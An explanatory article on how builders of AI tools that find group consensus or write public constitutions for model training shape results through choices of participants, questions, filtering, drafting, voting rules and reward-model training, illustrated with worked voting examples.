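# Design choices in AI tools that find consensus and write public constitutions

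## How the tools work and where their builders choose

Several AI companies and research groups have built tools that turn many people's opinions into one text on the group's behalf. Some, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, write a group statement, a sentence or paragraph that all members of a group could endorse. Others produce a constitution, which in this field means a list of principles for training an AI model. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, produced one from the votes of about 1,000 Americans in a joint experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered grants for ten further experiments. In all of these projects, the builders decide how the participants' opinions become a text.

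### Five opinions and one sentence

This invented example combines steps from several real tools. A company that makes an AI assistant wants the public's view on medical advice, and a survey firm finds it five people: a nurse, a student, a retired bus driver, a pharmacist and the mother of a boy with epilepsy. All five belong to the firm's online panel and have used a chatbot before, as the company requested. The company asks them one question: "When should an AI assistant give medical advice?" The word "when" implies that it sometimes should. The company sends no background reading, such as error rates or a doctor's opinion, and gives everyone five minutes to write.

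The nurse has seen patients come in late because they trusted a website, and she wants the assistant to send people to a doctor. The student cannot get an appointment and wants direct answers. The bus driver would forbid the assistant from giving any medical advice. The pharmacist would allow warnings about drugs that interact, but no doses. The mother wants help at three in the morning, and adds that the company should pay if the advice does harm. A moderator deletes her remark about the company paying as off-topic, because it concerns the company's liability and not the assistant's behaviour.

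A language model now turns the five texts into sixteen drafts. It is instructed to find common ground, so no draft mentions that one of the five people wants a ban. A second model estimates how each person would rank the drafts, a formula combines the estimates, and the group receives the top-ranked draft: "An AI assistant should explain symptoms and medicines in general terms, admit when it is unsure, and send anyone with urgent symptoms to a doctor." All five tick "agree" or "somewhat agree", though the bus driver is unenthusiastic.

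The company still has to reword the one agreed sentence, because its training method needs instructions that begin "Choose the response that". An engineer writes "Choose the response that best explains symptoms in general terms and is most open about its uncertainty." The engineer left out the mention of a doctor, thinking that another principle covered urgent cases. The company trains its next assistant on the new line and announces that the public wants AI to explain medicine.

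Nobody in this story cheated, but the company and its contractors made decisions at eight points where the five participants had no say: the choice of participants, the question, the information supplied, the filtering of inputs, the drafting, the ranking, the translation into principles and the use of the result. Each is a design choice, meaning a decision made by a tool's builders or operators, not its participants, that could alter the result. Such a choice may make no difference. Another moderator might have kept the mother's remark about liability, and the winning sentence might still have been the same, since nobody else had raised the point. The way to find out is to run the procedure both ways, or to work out mathematically what the other way would have produced.

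### The machinery

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Habermas Machine began as such a model. Its builders then fine-tuned two copies, which means they trained each one further on a smaller, selected set of examples to shift what it tends to produce. The first copy, the drafter, learned from group statements that participants had rated highly. The second, the reward model, learned from participants' rankings. Given one person's written opinion and one draft, the reward model estimates, as a number, how far that person would agree with the draft.

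The machine computes that number for every pairing of person and draft, turns each person's numbers into a ranking, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. The builders call this a simulated election. Every vote at this stage is a prediction, and people cast real votes later. In the experiments that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, groups of about five people wrote their opinions in private, ranked a few drafts, criticised the winner in writing and then ranked a revised batch. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) puts the number of drafts that people ranked at four. If the machine writes thirty-two drafts, as in the 2026 paper's example, and shows four, the reward model and the voting rule have eliminated twenty-eight before anyone in the group reads any of the drafts.

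On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements themselves, without a drafter, and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software keeps the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It compresses the table into a flat map on which each person is a point and people who voted alike lie close together, then divides the map into clusters, the opinion groups. The organisers can then look for statements that do well in every group, which are not always the ones with the most votes overall. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes on a modified version of Polis, and the software found two opinion groups.

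*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for training a model to follow such statements. The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and rewrites it. The builders then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each of many further prompts, and a model picks the one that better fits a given principle. These picks, mixed with human judgements about which answers are helpful, train a reward model, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A principle affects the picks only where the two answers differ in a way relevant to it, so the choice of prompts matters as well as the wording of the principles.

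The same eight points of choice look like this in the two projects with the fullest records:

| Point of choice | Habermas Machine | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | UK adults, mostly from a crowdsourcing site, plus a representative sample of 200 | US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who already knew of generative AI |
| Question | About 5,500 policy questions, which a language model drafted and the researchers vetted | An invitation to help pick rules for an AI chatbot |
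| Information supplied | No expert testimony or fact-finding phase, even in the virtual citizens' assembly | Instructions, answers to common questions, and 21 example statements |
| Filtering of inputs | No fact-checking or moderation by the machine | Moderators reduced 1,127 statements to 275 |
| Drafting | A fine-tuned language model | Participants wrote the statements; the team merged similar ones |
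| Ranking | Predicted rankings pick the drafts to show; people's own rankings pick the winner | Votes, with a score for agreement across opinion groups and a cut-off |
| Translation into principles | None | The team reworded statements by hand |
| Use of the result | Research | Training of an experimental model |

### From Polis to 2026

The main cases fall within little more than a decade, and most of them within three years.

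- **2014:** Colin Megill launched Polis, by Revel and Pénigaud's dating, and Taiwan went on to use it to gather views on the regulation of Uber.
- **December 2022:** Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI, with a short list of principles that they had picked themselves in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way.
- **April and May 2023:** DeepMind's team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with the Habermas Machine, in three weekly sessions of an hour.
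- **May 2023:** In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for prototypes of a democratic process to decide how AI systems should behave.
- **October 2023:** Anthropic and CIP released the Public constitution, their name for the list from the Polis vote, and compared a model trained on it with a twin trained on the Standard constitution, which Anthropic had written.
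- **June 2024:** Huang and colleagues presented the full account of that experiment at an academic conference.
- **October 2024:** The journal *Science* published the Habermas Machine experiments, which had 5,734 participants in all; in the one that compared the machine with human mediators (75 groups, 439 people), participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time.
- **2026:** Several of the machine's builders returned to it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and asked what it would take to make such a mediator fair to every participant.

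### Three meanings of "hidden"

A builder's choice can be hidden in three senses, which call for different remedies. The builder may keep the choice secret, so that no outsider can examine it. The builder may describe it in a paper but not show it to participants as they vote or write. Or the choice may be public but its effect unknown, because nobody has compared the result with what another choice would have produced.

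The builders of these tools have been largely open about their work. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the post that announced the 2023 experiment, gives a long list of judgement calls, along with the alternatives the team rejected and some mistakes it admitted. The team wrote that such decisions are "typically undisclosed or under-discussed". Huang and colleagues released the anonymised data and the code, and wrote that merging and rewording statements gives researchers "degrees of freedom", meaning room for choices that could change the finding. DeepMind published its questions and data. OpenAI required its grant recipients to publish a report and release their code under an open licence.

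Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements. The notice was honest, but participants could not tell from it that predicted votes had already eliminated most of the drafts. The Americans who used Polis learned from the instructions that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that AI researchers who wanted to follow the public's values were running the process. After the voting, the team selected, merged and reworded the statements, so the model was trained on different wordings from the ones people had voted on.

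The most common gap is that builders openly report a design choice but don't test whether it mattered. The Polis organisers placed 21 seed statements in the pool before anyone arrived, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Both accounts of the experiment call it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because the public's statements soon outnumbered them and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. That argument is reasonable, but the organisers didn't test it by comparing two seed sets. The pilots also give some reason to doubt it. Without seeds, people were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope, so having examples did affect what they wrote. DeepMind's researchers did test some of their choices, by removing parts of the Habermas Machine and measuring the effect on participants' endorsement, meaning how far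 people said they agreed with a statement.

### Why the procedure matters

Who chooses the voting rule matters because others cite these tools' outputs as the voice of a public. When *Science* published the Habermas Machine paper, The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024) introduced the tool as better than humans at summarising "the collective opinion of the group". OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presents a list of AI risks from a CIP pilot as reflecting "the key concerns of the US public", and says the list will inform the criteria for releasing models. The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the Public model's equal or better performance as pointing towards more democratic alignment. That inference needs care. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%), which suggests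 that training on the public's list did little to reduce ability, but is not evidence that a different procedure would have produced the same list from the same people.

Some of these claims also go beyond what people said on the day. Deliberative polling, an older method that surveys people before and after they study and discuss an issue, tries to find what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the question. Revel and Pénigaud point out that this is a hypothetical will, not an existing one. They also argue that no collective will exists independently of some procedure for finding it, which would mean that nobody can check a tool's output against the true answer. Even for readers who don't accept the whole argument, their example shows a practical difficulty. One statement has the approval of 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and another has the approval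 of 30% and 35%. If the parties are of equal size, a plain count favours the first statement by 45% to 32.5%, while a rule that looks for support across the divide favours the second. The choice of rule therefore changes what the tool reports as the public's view, even though no voter has changed their mind.

Whoever sets the procedure therefore partly determines the answer. Revel and Pénigaud themselves insist that such representations are not arbitrary, because they respond to real changes in people's preferences. One participant in the Anthropic experiment proposed that AI should be an ordained minister, and probably no sensible rule would have put this in the constitution. The builders have more influence over statements that divide people. The Polis users voted on whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, and whether it should put individual liberty above collective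 welfare. Both statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them, but one might have passed under a rule that ignored the groups.

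## What mathematics shows about the rule that picks the winner

Anyone can apply two voting rules to the same ballots and see whether the winner changes, without participants or a language model. Even with only five voters, two widely accepted rules can pick different winners.

### Five voters, two winners

Suppose three people rank draft statements A over B over C, and two others rank B over C over A. The Habermas Machine would combine these rankings with the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the software project Debian.

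The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by five to zero. A draft that beats every other draft wins, so A wins even though two of the five people put it last.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. For example, four of nine voters might rank A over B over C, while three rank B over C over A and two rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as the victory in it with the fewest votes for the winning side. A wins because its chain through B to C has a strength of 6, compared with 5 for C's direct win over A, and its direct win over B has a strength of 6, compared with 5 for B's chain through C to A.

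Borda counting, another old and common rule, gives points for position. With three drafts, each person's first choice gets two points, their second choice one and their last choice none. In the group of five, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2, and nobody ranks B last.

Both results are defensible. Three of the five people prefer A to B, so adopting B would overrule the majority. But if the aim is a statement that everyone can accept, B looks better, since it is the first choice of two people and the second choice of the other three. The ballots don't show which aim the group has, so whoever picks the rule decides that for them.

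### Copies of a draft

Tessler and colleagues chose their rule for its "independence of clones", so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. Clones are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. Under a rule with this property, adding copies of an option neither helps nor harms it.

A language model that writes sixteen drafts will often write several that are nearly the same. Suppose three of five voters prefer draft A to draft B, and the model writes three versions of A. If each of A's supporters has a different favourite version, a count of first choices elects B, with two votes against one for each version of A. Under the Schulze method, every version of A still beats B by three to two, so some version of A wins.

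Borda counting has the opposite weakness. Suppose a near-copy of A, called A2, is added to the original three drafts, and all five people rank it just below A. With four drafts, each person's ranking gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A now gets 11 points, B gets 9, A2 gets 6 and C gets 4, so the winner changes from B to A even though nobody has changed their mind about either. A drafting model could therefore change the result of a Borda count by producing near-copies of a draft.

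*Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) names only one other well-established rule, Ranked Pairs, that shares two of the Schulze method's advantages: independence of clones, and monotonicity, which means that a winner cannot lose because a voter ranks it higher. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason for choosing the Schulze method. This resistance matters more in the participants' own vote than in the simulated one, where a model predicts the rankings and nobody can misreport them. Participants could still exaggerate in the written opinions that the model uses to make its predictions.

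Independence of clones protects drafts against their copies, but it does nothing for a minority that loses every comparison by one vote. In the example with five voters, A wins under the Schulze method with or without the copy, and the same two people rank A below both alternatives each time. The example seems to count against Revel and Pénigaud's description of the property as a way to enforce some notion of balanced representation.

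### A veto for minorities

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) mainly object that the Habermas Machine lets a slight majority override everyone else. As they describe it, the machine runs the Schulze method on sixteen drafts, using predicted rankings, and keeps the winner. It does this four times, then participants rank the four winners and the same rule picks the final statement. A slight majority can decide the result at either stage. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. Because the Schulze method is independent of clones, it counts the 99 as one option, and the insult wins if slightly more than half the voters prefer it.

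They would judge a winner by the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A coalition of voters can block a draft if its members all prefer a large enough share of the other drafts to it. That share must exceed 100% minus the coalition's percentage of the voters, so a coalition of 30% must agree on more than 70% of the drafts. The core consists of the drafts that no coalition can block. Almost any minority of more than 1% of the voters can block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the drafts to it.

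Two of the five voters dislike A. They make up 40% of the group, so to block A they must both prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. They both prefer B and C, which are 67% of the drafts, so they block A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the whole group blocks C. To block B, the three voters who prefer A to it would need to prefer more than 40% of the drafts, but they prefer only A, which is 33%. B is the only draft that no group blocks.

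Adding A2 changes the winner to A, although the five voters' views about A, B and C stay the same. B and C now make up only half of the drafts, which is too few for the two voters to block A. The three voters who prefer both A and A2 to B can block B, because half of the drafts is enough for a group of three.

| Rule | Winner among A, B and C | Winner after A2 joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | A | A |
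| Borda counting | B | A |
| Proportional veto core | B | A |

Chooi and colleagues deliberately accept this dependence. They use the mix of drafts to measure how much influence each coalition deserves, and they warn that the mix must therefore be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, having a model write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. But a small coalition can easily veto any draft that the model seldom writes, whether it is an insult or a blunt statement of an unusual position. Replacing the Schulze method with a veto rule would protect minorities better but also give the drafting model more power.

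Chooi and colleagues ask whether sixteen drafts are enough. They prove that the number of drafts needed to come close to the core grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many drafts and four times as many questions to voters.

To compare the rules on less contrived ballots, the researchers had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements as each voter would. Each rule was given 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then measured how far its winner fell short of the core for all 100. This shortfall is roughly the share of voters that would have to be left out of every coalition before none could block the winner. On abortion, the mean shortfall was 0.0008 for a rule designed to pick from the core, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0108 for the Schulze method. Picking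 the statement with the most first choices gave 0.0865, which was worse than picking one at random (0.0609).

Borda did better than Schulze on all six topics, and the rules ranked in the same order on recorded preferences from a public library of election data. But even on abortion, the Schulze method's worst topic, its shortfall was only about one voter in a hundred. The researchers also measured success by the criterion they recommend, so a rule designed to meet it was bound to do well.

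If a builder drops the explicit rule and asks a language model to write the common ground itself, the result depends on what the model treats as the middle ground. Chooi and colleagues tested this approach. Given the voters' rankings or descriptions, the model did about as well as the ordinary voting rules. When the researchers restricted the simulated electorate to conservatives, the model's statements on three divisive topics got much worse, sometimes worse than a random pick, while the veto rule's score stayed close to zero. They had expected this, because developers train such models to suit the general population.

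### Strength of feeling

All of these rules work from rankings, and a ranking doesn't record how much anyone cares. The three people who chose A might barely prefer it to B while the two who put it last find it intolerable, or the three might feel strongly while the two are nearly indifferent. The ballots are identical in both cases, so each rule gives the same result. Borda's points don't measure intensity either, because every step in a ranking counts the same.

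The Habermas Machine's reward model produces numerical scores, but the system keeps only the rankings they imply. One argument for this is that the model learned from rankings, so the size of the gap between two of its scores is weak evidence of how strongly a person feels.

The alternative is to combine the numbers directly with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's approval into one score for the group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, report that Bakker and colleagues took this route in 2022 in an earlier consensus-writing system, which measured how acceptable a statement was to the group with such a function. The simplest one adds up the predicted approvals. An egalitarian function looks only at the least satisfied person. Multiplying the approvals gives a result in between. Here are three invented drafts, with predicted approval on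 a scale from 1 to 7:

| Draft | Approval of the five members | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 29 | 1 | 2,401 |
| Q | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 3,125 |
| R | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 32 | 4 | 9,604 |

The sum favours P over Q, though one member rejects P outright. The lowest score and the product both favour Q. Between Q and R, the lowest score still favours Q, so four people lose two points each so that a fifth can gain one. The sum and the product favour R. A builder who wants to protect dissenters has to decide how much the rest of the group should give up for them, and each formula sets a different amount.

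The formulas also react differently to mistakes. If the model misjudges one person by two points, the sum changes by two points out of about thirty, but the egalitarian score may depend entirely on that one prediction. Every formula of this kind also assumes that one person's 5 means about the same as another's, an assumption that rankings don't require.

Fish and colleagues use an adjustable version that maximises the approval of the person in position r, counting down from the most satisfied, instead of the lowest approval in the group. The choice of r determines how many people a "shared" statement may leave out. The formula protects the least satisfied member if r equals the size of the group, but needs to please only one person if r is 1. With r set to 4 in the group of five, P beats Q by 7 to 5 because the formula ignores the one objector.

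### Multiplying across groups

Collective Constitutional AI used a product as well, but multiplied across opinion groups instead of individuals. Huang and colleagues took the formula for group-aware consensus from Polis. For a statement s and a set of opinion groups G, it is:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g in G

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g votes "agree" on statement s. It is an estimate because most people vote on only some of the statements. The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does. Huang and colleagues chose it to give some protection against a "tyranny of the majority".

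Suppose the software divides 1,000 voters into a group of 900 and a group of 100. If 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one agree with a statement, 915 people support it, and its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. If 86% of each group agrees with another statement, 860 people support it, and its score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The second statement ranks higher, though it has 55 fewer supporters. The formula protects the small group by giving it as much weight as the large one.

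The score then depends on how the clustering algorithm divides people, and the number of clusters alone can change it. If the algorithm divides the same 1,000 people into three clusters instead of two, with 86% agreement in each, the score falls from 0.74 to 0.64, although no vote has changed. Collective Constitutional AI had two opinion groups and an effective cut-off of 0.723, which a score of 0.74 would have met but 0.64 would not.

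That comparison is a little unfair, because the team didn't fix the cut-off in advance. It kept the highest-scoring statements up to a set number of ideas, so if a third cluster had lowered the scores, the cut-off would have fallen too. The list would change if the statements changed order, and an extra cluster can also cause that. For example, suppose there are two groups of 500. Statement X has 86% support in both and scores 0.74. Statement Y has 95% in one group and 80% in the other, so it scores 0.76 and ranks above X. If the algorithm splits the second group into two halves that each support Y at 80%, that group counts twice and the score for Y drops to 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.61, below X's new score of 0.64.

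The formula protects only the minorities that the algorithm finds. The 14% of each group who reject a statement may share a disability or a religion that matters a great deal to the subject. Unless they also vote alike on enough other statements to form a cluster, their objection counts against the statement no more than scattered dissent would. Chooi and colleagues see an advantage in the veto core because it gives every possible coalition fair weight without anyone having to define the groups first.

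Revel and Pénigaud describe an odder failure that can affect any method that looks for agreement across groups. If 100 Democrats agree with one another on everything and 100 Republicans do the same, except that one Democrat and one Republican share an opinion that nobody else holds, such a method can present that opinion as common ground. For example, if a method multiplies the two parties' levels of support, the shared opinion scores 1% times 1%, which is tiny but still higher than the 100% times 0% for a statement that one whole party supports and the other rejects. A high cut-off excludes such opinions, but a tool that always reports its few top-scoring statements would not.

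### A slate instead of a single statement

Fish and colleagues avoid some of these conflicts with a method called generative social choice, which produces a short list of statements, or slate, instead of a single statement. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, and the statements may contradict one another. The researchers prove that the slate has a property they call balanced justified representation.

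Suppose each of k statements is matched to n/k of the n people, rounding up or down where necessary. The slate has the property if some such matching leaves no neglected group. A group is neglected if it has at least n/k members who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their matched statement below that level. The other statement can be any that someone could write, including one that no participant submitted. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view strongly enough have a claim to representation.

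To choose a slate of five statements for 100 people, the procedure first has a language model look for the statement whose 20th-highest rating would be as high as possible. It matches that statement to the 20 people who like it best and sets them aside. It then repeats the search with the remaining 80 people, and so on until the slate is full.

Suppose, for contradiction, that 20 people would all have given some statement a 5, but each ended up with a statement they rate lower. Consider the first round that removed any of them. All 20 were still present when it began, so the search must have found a statement at least as good as the one they would all have given a 5, and everyone removed in that round must have rated their statement at least 5. That includes at least one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee is modest because it ensures only that at least one member of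 the group gets a statement they rate 5 or higher, and the other nineteen may not.

The theorem also assumes a language model that always predicts ratings correctly and always finds the best statement. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came to this, using 100 Americans' views on abortion. They hid one of each person's ratings, had the model predict it from the rest of the answers, and repeated this for five statements. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Where two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. These results are good but fall short of what the theorem assumes. The model was also poor at working out which people could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that.

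Another difficulty is that a model can read only so many opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each request can cover no more than an eighth of the participants, then in the worst case no procedure can keep the promise without an exponentially growing number of requests. Their worst case is artificial, with a vast number of statements that each please only one small set of people. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions like religious to secular, random samples can keep the promise with high probability, and the samples needn't grow with the population.

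In *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee that allows for the model's errors. A group has a claim only if it exceeds the earlier minimum size by some factor and its members would gain more than some number of rating levels. Both margins grow with the model's errors. The procedure works without anyone knowing how large the errors are, but a builder has to measure them to tell participants how strong the guarantee is.

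Boehmer and colleagues also limit the slate's total length instead of fixing the number of statements, which makes the balance between opinions visible. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the other person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each view looks like an even split. Their rule would give the majority's view nine-tenths of the words.

A slate works well for showing readers what a public thinks, but less well for training an AI model, because someone would first have to reconcile its conflicting principles. Collective Constitutional AI also produced a list, but it scored each statement separately, so no group was guaranteed a share of the list. A concern that mattered greatly to a tenth of the participants and left the others unsure could be left off every time.

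### How often the rule matters

The proofs and invented electorates show that the choice of rule can change the result, but how often it does depends on how people vote. When all five members of a group rank the same draft first, the Schulze method, Borda counting and the veto core all select it. Schulze cites simulations from 2009 in which his method and its predecessor, which picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, agreed in almost 99% of cases. Those two rules are closely related, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Schulze and Borda would agree. It is also weak evidence about real groups, such as five people in Britain discussing the voting age, because the ballots were simulated. The better test is to rerun recorded votes under another rule and count the winners that change. DeepMind and the Collective Constitutional AI team have both released data from their experiments,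 so outsiders can try this.

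## Builders' records: how the Habermas Machine was trained

A recount can test the voting rule, but not how the votes were produced. In the Habermas Machine, one model writes the drafts and another produces the first votes. DeepMind's researchers chose the questions, people and ratings used to train both models. The main record of those choices is the 2024 *Science* paper by Tessler and colleagues, whose supplement contains 84 figures and 55 tables.

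The earlier consensus-writing system that used a social welfare function came from several of the same researchers, and its records show what else they could have done. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, with an appendix on how they filtered questions and raters. The team kept some of its choices for the Habermas Machine and changed others:

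| Choice | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Seed questions written by the researchers | 152 | 175 |
| Questions a language model produced from them | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Questions left after vetting | 2,922 | About 5,500 |
| Rounds of training for the drafter | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the reward model | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| What the reward model learned from | Ratings of agreement | Rankings, plus ratings of quality |
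| Drafts per selection | 16 | 16 |
| How predictions pick a draft | Social welfare function | Schulze method |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets.

### The questions

The researchers wrote the 175 seed questions themselves. They showed examples of these to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and had it write 10,000 more. They reviewed the new questions for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to stimulate varied discussion, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The final set excluded about 45% of the questions.

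The 2022 appendix gives a fuller account of such a review. Bakker and colleagues checked every question by hand and had seven reasons for rejecting one:

- It made no sense.
- It needed technical jargon.
- It might provoke extremist or discriminatory views, especially about groups that British equality law protects, such as disabled people or members of a religion.
- It proposed violence.
- It concerned a decision for another country.
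- It was too narrow or too broad for reasonable disagreement.
- It rested on a false assumption.

They rejected only about a sixth of the questions. The later review was either much stricter or had to deal with more repeats.

Rejecting questions about protected groups is defensible, because paid participants might otherwise have to read abuse about themselves. But it also removes disputes in which a minority has a lot to lose, where a tool for finding common ground most needs testing. If the reviewers of the Habermas Machine's questions followed a similar rule, its training and trials covered milder disputes than a government consultation might. The reviewers did keep some contentious subjects, including immigration and Brexit. Both were among the nine questions for the virtual citizens' assembly, which the researchers picked from topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important,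 giving those participants a small, indirect say over the agenda.

The team also chose the form of the questions. In 2022 its software kept a question only if it contained the word "should", and the Habermas Machine's published examples follow the same pattern. People are likely to answer "Should the National Health Service be privatised?" with a statement somewhere between yes and no. If the researchers had asked how the country should pay for health care, people might have brought up insurance, charges or higher taxes. But unlike an open question, a yes-or-no question gives researchers a position they can measure before and after the discussion.

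### The people and their ratings

The drafter's training data came from 2,473 of the crowdsourced participants, in 578 groups. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues gives a lower figure of 2,110 and describes the sample as reasonably representative, except that it had too few people over 65. The alternative was a stratified sample, which the team used only after training, for the virtual assembly.

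The groups discussed 1,630 questions, fewer than three per group. A session normally covered three, so most questions probably went to a single group of four or five people. The machine needs to predict from someone's own paragraph whether that person will like a draft. For training this skill, many topics with a few people each may well be more useful than a few topics with many people. The same data would be a poor guide to what Britain thinks about the voting age. The researchers also sorted the questions into 105 clusters by subject and kept 12 topics out of the training to test the machine on unfamiliar ones.

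Participants never talked to each other. Tessler and colleagues call this "caucus mediation", after the practice of mediators who meet each side of a dispute in private. In 2026 they said that people who write privately feel less pressure to say what others want to hear, but may not build the trust and empathy that can come from meeting face to face.

Each person had five minutes to write each opinion, and the opinions averaged 65 words. In the 2022 study, which had the same time limit, the researchers also asked people not to consult outside sources and disabled pasting in the text box, because they wanted people's own views.

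After reading the drafts, each participant gave two ratings, one for personal agreement and one for the quality of the argument regardless of their own view. Participants also ranked the drafts by how much they agreed with them.

In 2022 every participant rated every draft twice, in a new random order the second time, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough. This left 1,028 of the 1,524 people in the training data. The cut-off had a sound basis, because the early data showed two fairly distinct clusters of raters, one consistent and one not. Most of the inconsistent raters were presumably clicking without much thought, but the filter may also have removed people who were torn about an issue or who saw a draft differently after reading the others.

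### The drafting model

Builders often fine-tune a model on human-written examples, but Bakker and colleagues used the model's own drafts because participants had rated many of them highly enough. The first drafts came from an unmodified Chinchilla, which the researchers prompted with a few sentences based on the reports of citizens' juries, small panels of the public that consider a question. The team's idea of how a consensus statement should sound therefore influenced the drafts before anyone rated them, and the ratings could only favour some of the model's drafts over others.

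The Habermas Machine's drafter started from the same Chinchilla model. According to the explainer *habermas machine*, which draws on the supplement, the team trained it in three rounds on roughly 5,000 examples each. In each round, new participants rated the current model's statements, and the researchers trained the model on those with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7, along with top statements from earlier rounds.

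The drafter learned from ratings of quality, not agreement, so a statement could enter the training data even if many of its readers disagreed with it. Because the ratings were averaged, a statement could also enter when one reader thought it poor. For example, a statement rated 7, 7, 6, 5 and 2 averages 5.4 and passes, but a rule that required at least a 4 from everyone would have excluded it.

The cut-off of 5 is one of the few choices that the records show the team testing during development. In 2022 the team tried cut-offs from 4 to 6 in steps of half a point. Raising the cut-off gives the model better examples but fewer of them. The team judged each option on statements that participants had rated above 6, and 5 worked best. The test supports the choice as a way to imitate well-rated statements, but it doesn't show whether another cut-off would have changed which view a group ended up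 endorsing.

The builders did much less to make the drafts differ. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the machine had no special mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of drafts and only blocked exact duplicates. The 2022 system shuffled the order of the opinions for each draft, which added some variety and kept the same person's opinion from always coming first. Neither step ensures that a minority's preferred compromise appears among the sixteen drafts.

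The 2026 paper suggests that drafts should, on average, mirror the spread of opinion in the group. The builders could check this roughly by converting opinions and drafts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring how close the two sets are. They call this measure imperfect because good common ground is often a new framing that resembles nobody's original opinion.

### From rankings to scores

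To train the reward model, the researchers had participants rank four drafts at a time, then broke each ranking into six pairwise comparisons, such as "this person preferred A to B".

They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives draft A a score of r(A) and draft B a score of r(B) for a particular person, the predicted chance that this person prefers A is:

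P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B. From the gap of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. If the person ranked A higher, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person ranked B higher, which the model had given a 27% chance, training moves the scores closer together, by about 2.7 times as much. After many thousands of these corrections, the scores reproduce most of the rankings.

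Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The model therefore can't learn from the pairs whether someone would welcome both drafts or reject both. A person who thinks all four drafts are terrible produces the same six pairs as someone who would happily sign any of them, if both rank the drafts in the same order.

The builders partly filled this gap with a second training task, in which the reward model learned to predict whether participants had rated a statement's quality as high or low. These ratings provide something of an absolute standard, but they measure how good the argument is rather than how much anyone agrees with it. A well-argued draft could therefore rank higher in the model's predictions than agreement alone would justify.

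The 2022 reward model learned from agreement ratings instead. The researchers also converted these into pairs, but threw out any pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, so someone who rated one draft 6 and another 5 counted as having no preference. They did this because the model then learned faster and predicted better. Rankings keep such slight differences, so they capture more of what people think but also record preferences that people may barely hold.

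Tessler and colleagues later explained that they moved from welfare functions to a ranked vote because they found comparing scores between people questionable, and because adding up scores may reward exaggeration.

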